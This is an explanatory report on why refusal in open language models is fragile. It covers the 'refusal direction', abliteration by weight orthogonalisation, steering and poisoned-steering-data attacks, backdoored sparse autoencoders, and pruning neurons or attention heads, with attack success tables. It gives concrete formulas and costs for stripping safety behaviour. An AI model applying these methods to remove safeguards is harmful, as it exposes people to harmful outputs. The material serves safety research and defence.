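# Compact features as a weakness in language models: how they are attacked and how safety behaviour can be spread out

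## What is a compact feature, and who could tamper with one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers have found that some of the model's behaviours, especially refusal, depend on a small part of the network. In several open models, changing one direction in the internal activations, or a few neurons or attention heads, switches the behaviour off or triggers it when it should not occur.

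A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous". It is compact when someone can read or change it through one direction or a small number of neurons, heads or weights. Compactness makes a model easier to understand or adjust, but it may also be a weakness. How serious it is depends on whether other parts of the network can produce the behaviour when the small part fails, and on who can access the network's internals.

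### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The stream is only the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each addition stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

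A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel, each of which takes information from the residual stream of some tokens and adds it to the stream of another. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden layer, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is a neuron, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

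Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the whole layer as two additions. For the token at position i, with residual stream xᵢ:

m = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = m + FeedForward(m)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so an attacker who alters the stream at one point also alters the input to every later layer.

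### Features as directions

Nothing in a language model's design requires each feature to have its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for features along any direction, not just along the coordinate axes. A feature's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction.

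This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to early work on word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. They caution that some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures, and that results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout told black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a model represents a feature linearly holds only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset.

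They also distinguish between reading a feature and showing that the model uses it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can show that the information is present. To test whether the information affects the output, researchers intervene by changing the activation and seeing if the behaviour changes. Only a feature that the model uses is worth tampering with.

Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 when present and the other subtracts 1, so a positive value signals the first and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens on one input in ten thousand if each appears independently on one input in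 a hundred. Superposition works because the features are rarely active, but it makes them overlap, so a push along one direction also shifts the readings along any direction that is not at right angles to it.

To separate the packed features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z = φ(Eh + b), where E is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets and φ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c, a weighted sum of the few directions (columns of D) whose entries in z are active, plus an offset c. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common version in which training balances the accuracy of the rebuilt activation against a penalty on activity in z.

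People can often name the resulting units, but the units are estimates of the model's features and can be wrong. Shi and colleagues report a unit for words beginning with S that did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific unit for that word responded instead. They also describe an artificial dataset with two underlying features, on which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 units scored better on the training objective than the best two-unit dictionary.

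### Two meanings of "sparse"

A feature in a sparse autoencoder is called "sparse" because it is zero on most inputs, but work on neurons and attention heads uses the word for a behaviour that only a few components carry. These properties are independent. A feature for an obscure legal term could be active once in a million tokens and still draw on hundreds of neurons, while a single neuron could be active on every token and be the only one that carries a particular behaviour.

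Rare activity does not make a feature easy to break. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token of a prompt at a time and found that this could drastically change which autoencoder units were most active. In one model, only about 20–30% of the original set remained. The language model's underlying representation was mostly robust. When they trained probes on the model's own activations to detect the general concept in each prompt, such as harmfulness, the share of prompts on which the probes missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models and four datasets.

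A behaviour that normally relies on a few components may still be hard to remove without damaging the rest of the model. If the attention head that usually carries the behaviour fails, other heads may be able to produce it. Measurements on the intact model can miss this redundancy, so testing for it requires disabling the head. The component may also do other work, in which case disabling it damages the model so broadly that the attacker gains little.

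Any matrix that adds to the residual stream can contribute to the same direction. Arditi and colleagues list these matrices as the embedding matrices at the start and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block. A feature can therefore be compact as a direction but spread across many neurons and heads. A defence that spreads it over more components may leave the direction as exposed as before.

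### Adding a direction and projecting one out

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The edit adds or removes a direction, which researchers often find by averaging the activations on prompts that have some property and subtracting the average on prompts that lack it. The refusal direction, for example, is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

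Let h be an activation and u a direction of length 1. Adding the direction gives

h′ = h + αu

where α sets the strength of the push. Projecting the direction out takes away whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h · u is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Take h = (5, 0, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of h along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3. Three times u is (1.8, 2.4, 0), and subtracting it from h leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2). The dot product of this new vector with u is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so a later layer that uses only the component along u gets a value of zero.

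Removing the direction changed the second coordinate from 0 to −2.4. Unlike setting a coordinate to zero, removing a direction can therefore make an inactive coordinate active. It can also unintentionally change other features whose directions overlap with the removed one. For example, if another feature lies along (1, 0, 0), its reading drops from 5 to 3.2.

Addition with α = 2 raises the component along u by 2 on every input, while the change made by projection depends on the input. Projection removes 3 from this activation, would remove 10 from one whose component was 10, and does not change an activation with no component along u. Arditi and colleagues add their direction at only one layer but project it out at every layer and every token, because later layers could otherwise write it back.

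### Suppressing, forcing and triggering

Someone can suppress a feature by projection or by pruning, which sets chosen neurons, heads or weights to zero, so that the behaviour fails to appear when it should. They can also force the feature, by adding its direction or overriding a neuron with a chosen value, and make the behaviour appear when it should not. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. Redundancy helps mainly against suppression, because spare parts can supply a missing behaviour but do not by themselves stop a forced one.

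A more selective attacker ties a feature to a trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a certain kind of input arrives. A constant push along one direction affects every input, so the attacker needs another mechanism, in the steering code or in the weights, to switch the push on. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a steering plugin that promoted a chosen brand only on shopping questions.

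Researchers in this area often measure attack success rate and over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the attacked model answers harmfully, according to a judge that is usually another language model. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Both measurements are only as reliable as the judge and the prompts used.

### Who has the access

Anyone with a model's weights can steer, edit or fine-tune the model without asking anybody, and developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. *Activation Surgery* (2026) lists places where an attacker could overwrite activations: a personal workstation, a self-hosted server, a customised program for running models, or a research set-up that already inspects internal states.

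A host that runs a model for other people can also change its activations, and the users see only the text that comes back. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that steering attacks generally require direct access to the running model or its hidden states. But a third party who supplies a shared component can attack without that access if the host installs the component. The paper studies this kind of attack using a sparse autoencoder.

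Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, tested the same route with shared steering data. They tampered with datasets meant for harmless purposes, such as making a model reply in French, and the vectors made from this data also weakened refusal. In eight combinations of model and purpose, attack success rates reached 20–55%, 19 to 51 percentage points above the rates with clean data. A majority vote of three judge models decided what counted as success.

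Customers of a fine-tuning service have more indirect access. They supply training examples, and the training changes the weights, so they do not need to know which neurons or directions move. The number of people with this access depends on the providers, whose policies are diverging. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped letting organisations that had not used its self-serve fine-tuning platform before create training jobs there. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a company email that gives existing customers until 6 January 2027. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, a paid training service, opened to everybody in December 2025 with a trillion-parameter open-weight model among its offerings. Its customers control more than the training examples. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes them bringing their own code, rewards and loss function,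 the formula that training tries to minimise.

A user who can only type prompts has none of this access. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost surely puts a model in an internal state that no prompt can produce, because the possible prompts are countable and the space of internal states is continuous. The proof does not cover the rounding of numbers in compressed models, and a prompt might still produce the same behaviour without producing exactly the same state.

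In experiments by Mishra and colleagues on a Llama model with one billion parameters, prompts containing 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers got past refusal, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. This suggests that prompts and steering defeat refusal in different ways, so a defence against one may not stop the other. On Llama 3 8B, a simple text-only attack succeeded on 93% of harmful prompts and steering on 99%, with success measured by searching the replies for set phrases. On a version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the text attack succeeded on none of the prompts, but steering still succeeded on 91%. Mishra and colleagues ask evaluators to report the two kinds of vulnerability separately.

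## How does removing one direction stop a model refusing?

Refusal is the best-known compact feature. In each of 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues found one direction in the residual stream that switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The effect appeared both in models whose safety training used fine-tuning on example answers and in those that used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer.

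### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues first ran each model on 128 harmful requests from existing safety tests and 128 ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the user's message. These tokens are the same for every prompt because chat models wrap each message in a fixed template. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

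For one layer and one token position, let h(p) be the activation on prompt p. The difference in means is

r = (1/128) Σ h(p) over the harmful prompts − (1/128) Σ h(p) over the harmless prompts

Averaging smooths out much of the variation within each set, and subtracting cancels what the two sets share, such as the template. The result, r, is the average difference between the sets. It may reflect more than danger, since the harmful prompts also differ from the Alpaca tasks in topic and wording. We therefore can't conclude from the formula alone that r is related to refusal.

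Each layer and token position gives its own r, so each model has many candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They chose the one whose removal reduced refusal the most, considering only candidates that caused refusal on harmless prompts when added and hardly changed the model's predictions on those prompts when removed. They measured that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

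They also excluded candidates from the last layers. A direction there might just represent a word that often begins these models' refusals, such as "I" or "As", and removing it would only block that wording. To save time, they estimated refusal from the probability that a reply would begin with one of those words, instead of generating full replies. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

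### The two tests

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction on new prompts. They first removed it while each model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers.

In the second test, they added r while the models answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse. One Gemma model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

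Each reply received two scores. One came from a text search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, which classified the reply as safe or unsafe. The two scores can conflict. Asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one edited model explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another began with a stock refusal and then gave a harmful outline.

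Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they are more cautious about what it means. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it. Within the model, the direction may represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. Later researchers have also questioned whether a single direction can fully describe refusal.

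### From a run-time change to a permanent edit

Removing a direction while the model runs requires special software at every layer. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. They called this edit weight orthogonalisation, and it is the original form of abliteration.

Let u be r scaled to length 1, and let W be any matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with

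W′ = W − u uᵀW

Here uᵀ is u written as a row, so uᵀx is the dot product of u and x. The formula subtracts from each column of W the part that lies along u. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one column is (2, 1, 3). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has no component along u. The output of a matrix is a weighted sum of its columns, so if no column has a component along u, no output can have one.

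To see that this matches ablation at run time, let x be the residual stream just before W adds to it, and let t be the input to W. The stream becomes x + Wt. Ablation then removes the component along u:

(x + Wt) − u uᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − u uᵀx) + (W − u uᵀW)t

If ablation has removed the component along u from the stream at every earlier step, uᵀx is zero and the first bracket is x. The second bracket is W′. The result is x + W′t, which is what the edited matrix produces without ablation. The same argument applies to each later matrix. It also holds at the start of the model, because the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector, gets the same edit. Any constant offsets that the layers add need the same edit too.

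The edit requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Anyone can then run the edited model with ordinary software and share it as a normal download.

The equivalence holds only if each matrix writes directly to the stream. In some newer models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and recent OLMo models, a normalisation step in between multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that this can put part of the direction back. If the factors are 1, 2 and 1, the cleaned column (0.8, −0.6, 3) becomes (0.8, −1.2, 3), and its dot product with u is −0.48 instead of zero. When Young changed one abliteration method to allow for these factors, the new edit left less refusal in all four affected models. In the largest Gemma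 4 model tested, however, it also lowered the average score on five capability benchmarks by 21 percentage points.

### How often edited models give harmful answers

To compare the edit with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard test whose own classifier decides whether an attack succeeded. They ran 159 harmful requests on six of the models. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Someone who has the weights can leave those instructions out, so Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models both ways. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

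| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, the edit did about as well as an attack that optimises a separate string of text for each request, which succeeded 79.5% and 83.5% of the time. On Llama 2 with its system prompt, that attack succeeded 28–36% of the time, more often than the edit.

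The wording of the system prompts does not seem to explain the gap between the families. Llama 2's prompt has long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's has only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the success rate barely changed for the 7B model (75.5%) and fell only to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama 2 seems to be more responsive to system prompts in general, though the tests do not show why.

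These results complicate the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With the direction removed, instructions in the system prompt still kept Llama 2 from answering most harmful requests. The model apparently had another way to avoid answering, perhaps through its general ability to follow instructions. This gives little protection against someone who can delete the system prompt, but it suggests that a model can have some redundancy that a test without a system prompt would miss.

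### How an adversarial suffix weakens the direction

Some text-only attacks also act on the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to humans, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on the smallest Qwen model. They ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

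At the last token before the reply, the residual stream lined up closely with the refusal direction for harmful requests, both unchanged and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

On an ordinary harmful request, the eight attention heads that normally add the most to the refusal direction take information mainly from the request itself. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they added much less to the direction. The suffix therefore reduced the refusal signal where the model produces it, whereas ablation removes the signal afterwards.

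The evidence comes from one suffix and one small model. Earlier work cited by Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

### What the edit costs

Abliteration usually does little damage to a model's other abilities, which makes it more useful to an attacker. Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics before and after the edit. Scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

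On TruthfulQA, however, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points lower after the edit. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, topics on which a cautious model and an uncensored one might well answer differently. The selection step would not have prevented this drop, because it checked for side effects only on ordinary harmless prompts.

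The damage to a model's other abilities also depends on who does the editing and how. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four public abliteration tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool ran on every model, and only three models had the before-and-after scores needed to measure damage. GSM8K results ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8.

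Both extremes came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B. Heretic, a tool that searches automatically for the best edit, lowered its mathematics score from 70.9% to 52.1%. DECCP, which makes a single pass, raised it to 72.4%, and a third tool, ErisForge, left it at 70.5%. The gain is within the margin of error, but the large loss is not. Heretic's average loss on the three models was 7.8 points, mostly because of this one result, while the other two tools averaged losses of less than 0.3 points. Young made each edit only once and did not adjust the tools to remove the same amount of refusal, so we cannot reliably rank them from these results. The results do show that abliterating Yi-1.5-9B need not cause a large loss in mathematics.

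Young's 2026 study is larger, covering 42 edited versions of ten models. The average change over five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points. Some edits used newer methods that remove several directions or, in the case of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, do not assume any direction at all. Over-refusal also fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models, which many users would count as an improvement.

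Abliteration tools often try to limit damage by measuring how much the edit changes the first token of the model's reply to harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues did when selecting their direction. The study also found that, across 56 modified models, this measure had almost no correlation with the change in benchmark scores (−0.03). A measure based on whole replies had a stronger correlation (−0.48).

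### Changes where there is nothing to refuse

Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can do a task and reveal less about how it behaves when there is no right answer. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week, using the same prompts and software. With 18 weeks of data and five attempts at each prediction, the four models made 21,600 decisions. None of the models refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

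The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals. They predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often in the Gemma pair and 7.4 points more often in the Qwen pair, and both differences were well outside the margin of error. Their predictions were no more accurate. Fafuła had registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes the result more convincing.

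Other effects were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen but fell by 0.008 in Gemma. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but Fafuła chose the list of words only after the run. Another registered prediction, that the edited models would give fewer very low confidence ratings, failed because hardly any model gave such ratings.

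Fafuła had to discard one complete set of Gemma results because the edited model came with an outdated chat template that garbled the prompt. Both edited models also came from the same publisher. The study did not include a model edited along a random direction, so the optimism could come from removing refusal in particular or from disturbing the weights in general.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did include a random-direction control, in a very different experiment. The researchers added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model could detect the addition. They then repeated the test with part of the refusal direction removed. In all five models, detection improved in at least some settings, after allowing for false alarms. The largest gain in each model ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points, although for one model the average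 gain at a moderate strength was negligible. Removing a random direction of the same size usually brought no improvement. The false-alarm rates are rough, because each setting had only ten trials without an added concept. Even so, the control suggests that the refusal direction itself affects behaviour unrelated to harmful requests.

### How common edited models are

Most edited models are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the source of a widely repeated figure, counted 8,608 repositories there on 9 September 2025, with about 43 million downloads. The site had over two million models in total, and one popular unmodified Qwen model had almost as many downloads by itself. Hugging Face counts repeated downloads by the same person, so the number of users is unknown.

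The figure covers more than abliterated models, because Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" as well as keywords such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", and people can also remove refusal by fine-tuning. To check whether the models behaved as labelled, Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for a group of unmodified models.

Other counts differ because they use different methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

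The most recent count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the company found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on home computers. A language model sorted them, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

Automation seems to have sped up the release of uncensored models. Abliterating a model took some knowledge of how transformers work until Heretic, which appeared in late 2025, reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54% of the new ones in early 2026. Deleting an edited model from the site does little once others have copied it. Three accounts had made more than half of the compressed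 copies.

It is harder to find out what people do with these models, because most run on private machines. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended an uncensored model and classed a quarter of them as openly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware writing. The rest could have had legitimate uses. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in late April 2026.

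## How few neurons or attention heads does refusal depend on?

A single direction can control refusal even if thousands of neurons and heads contribute to it, so we cannot tell from the results on the refusal direction how many components refusal needs. Researchers test this by setting chosen components to zero and checking whether the model still refuses. In most of the open models they have tried, removing a few per cent, and sometimes less, of the weights, neurons or attention heads made the model answer most harmful requests. These percentages refer to different kinds of component and come from different tests, so the smallest is not necessarily the strongest result.

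### Finding the components

A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers can't test every combination. Instead, they score each component by its likely role in refusal, then remove the highest-scoring ones together.

Some scores compare activations, and *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two versions. One selects neurons whose activations on harmful requests differ most between a model with safety training and one without it. The other selects neurons that are active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones. Both find correlations, which can mislead. For example, a neuron that responds to chemistry terms will score highly if the harmful prompts mention chemistry more often than the harmless ones do.

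Other scores use gradients, which measure how quickly the training loss changes as one number in the model changes. Let L be the loss on a set of refusals, so that L rises as those refusals become less likely. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, score each weight w as

score(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

averaged over the examples. This estimates how much L would change if w became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to zero, which is only roughly true. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, apply the same idea to whole neurons but count only changes that would make refusal less likely.

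In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the refusal direction r to rank attention heads. They score each head by |o · r| / ‖r‖, the size of its contribution along r, where o is the head's output at the last token of the prompt. The score ignores the sign, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal also ranks high.

Researchers then remove the high-scoring components to test whether they matter. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) warns against doing this by setting a neuron to zero, because zero may be far from the neuron's usual values and disturb the model in ways unrelated to safety. The study instead replaces each neuron's activation with an average value and compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons.

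### Separating refusal from general ability

To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and write a coherent reply. Some of the weights that matter most for refusal therefore also matter for almost everything else the model does.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated this on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. (They use "neuron" for a single entry in a weight matrix, which this section calls a weight.) They scored the weights on refusals to one set of harmful instructions, then tested the pruned models on 100 others. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Removing the top-scoring weights from the 7B model ended refusal completely, but average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests fell from 58% to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Three of those tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing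 would score about 37.5%.

Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions, and removed only those that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. They also tried removing parts of each matrix's output instead of single weights. The best settings from their search gave these results for the 7B model, in per cent:

| Removed | Attack success, plain request | With adversarial suffix | With five sampled replies | Accuracy |
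|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of weights | 6–21 | 94–97 | 84–89 | 54–58 |
| 2–3% of weights | 70–92 | 97–99 | 91–95 | 51–53 |
| At most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 65–71 | 97–98 | 91–94 | 57–59 |

The unmodified model answered none of the plain requests. With under 1% of its weights removed, it still refused most of them unless the attacker also added a suffix or sampled five replies and kept any harmful one. Only the plain test included Llama 2's system prompt. This may explain part of the difference, since that prompt strongly affected the abliterated model.

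With 2–3% of the weights removed, plain harmful requests usually worked too. Accuracy on tests of general ability fell by 5 to 7 points, a loss Wei and colleagues describe as mild. But the model had scored only about 20 points above guessing, so it lost roughly a quarter to a third of that margin.

The results for ranks are cleaner. A matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which adds to the output along one direction, and its rank is the number of pieces it needs. For each matrix W, Wei and colleagues found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and those that mattered most for ordinary replies. They then subtracted

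ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where Πˢ keeps only the output along the refusal directions, and I − Πᵘ discards anything along the ordinary ones. If Πˢ covered just one direction, the same for every matrix, and Πᵘ were zero, this would be the weight edit used in abliteration.

The widely quoted figure of 2.5% refers to removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, but removing six or fewer worked about as well and hardly affected accuracy. The 13B model was harder to edit this way. Removing up to 120 of its 5,120 ranks gave success rates of 30–41% on plain requests, with accuracy at 60–62%. One setting reached a 91% success rate, but accuracy fell to 52%.

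### Removing neurons

Wei and colleagues found less overlap between refusal and general ability in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention blocks, which suggests that feed-forward neurons are a good place to look for the parts of the model that refusal depends on. In *NeuroStrike*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on each layer's feed-forward activations to separate over 7,000 harmful requests from over 7,000 harmless ones. They then pruned the neurons with unusually large classifier weights, which made up less than 0.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers.

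The paper covers more than 20 open models, but its best-known result comes from 11 of them, in which pruning raised average attack success from 12.1% to 76.9%. One of the 11, a small DeepSeek model, already answered 76.7% of the harmful requests before pruning. Without it, the average still rises from 5.7% to 76.5%. Success after pruning ranged from 41.2% for the smallest Gemma model to 89.1% for Phi-4.

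The exact share of neurons is less certain, because Wu and colleagues give it as 0.4% in their main results and 1.4% in a later comparison. The share is small partly because their method selects only outliers. When they relaxed the threshold and pruned 5.4% of neurons on average, one model stopped giving proper replies. Even at the standard setting, average scores fell by 2.4 to 6.4 percentage points on five of six language and reasoning tests and barely changed on the sixth.

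Refusal seems to depend on the same neurons even after further training. Wu and colleagues located these neurons in original models, then pruned them in 11 versions that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, programming or Japanese. Attack success rose from 25.1% to 78.5%. An attacker would not need to search again for each fine-tuned version.

Xie and colleagues tested several of the same models as *NeuroStrike* on the same 313 harmful requests. Under their most aggressive pruning, harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 14 to 279 (89%), compared with 79.6% in *NeuroStrike*. For Llama-3.2-3B they rose from 6 to 176 (56%), compared with 72.2%. Both studies found that refusal depends heavily on a limited set of neurons. In both, Qwen was the more fragile of these two models, by about 33 percentage points in the tests by Xie and colleagues but only about 7 in *NeuroStrike*.

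### Copying neurons instead of removing them

Discussions of pruning often cite another figure, that about 5% of neurons account for over 90% of a model's safety. It comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then gave a copy of each model extra safety training. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two copies. As the less safe copy wrote a reply, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those from the safer copy, token by token, without removing any neurons.

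On the main test set, replacing about 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total) in the less safe copy brought its score to over 90% of the safer copy's. Replacing the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. The score came from a model trained to rate how harmful a reply is, so it is not an attack success rate. On HarmBench requests, replacing the original 20,000 or so neurons closed 71–82% of the gap between the two copies.

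This shows that the chosen neurons can produce most of the effect of safety training, but not that a model would stop refusing without them. The training method also made the result more likely. It could only strengthen or weaken existing neurons in the feed-forward blocks, so any new safety behaviour had to originate there, whereas ordinary safety training can also change the attention heads.

Chen and colleagues also found a large overlap between the neurons that changed most in safety training and those that changed most in helpfulness training. When they copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe.

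### Removing attention heads

Huang and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen chat models. Three have 1,024 attention heads and the fourth has 784. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they ranked the heads by their contribution along the refusal direction, switched off the highest-ranked ones and had Llama Guard 3 judge the reply. Harmful answers became much more common after they switched off a moderate number of heads. In one example, Llama 3 answered a request in detail with 50 heads switched off, though it refused the same request with all heads on. In the examples from the other models, switching off only 20 to 40 heads was enough.

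The heads were ranked separately for each prompt, so the "50 heads" varied from prompt to prompt. But the lists overlapped a lot, and in Llama 2 a few heads ranked near the top for every prompt. Most of the important heads were in the middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used a different search method, found them mainly in the early layers. The location of the "safety heads" evidently depends on the search method.

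Several text-only attacks also reduced the combined contribution of the eight highest-ranked heads. This extends the earlier finding about a single adversarial suffix to more attacks and larger models, but it does not prove that the attacks work by reducing that contribution.

A head can carry a strong signal about whether an instruction is harmful without refusal depending on that head. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on every head in Llama-2 7B to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, and about half of the probes were more than 95% accurate. Yet pruning the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than pruning selected weights did, for the same loss of general ability.

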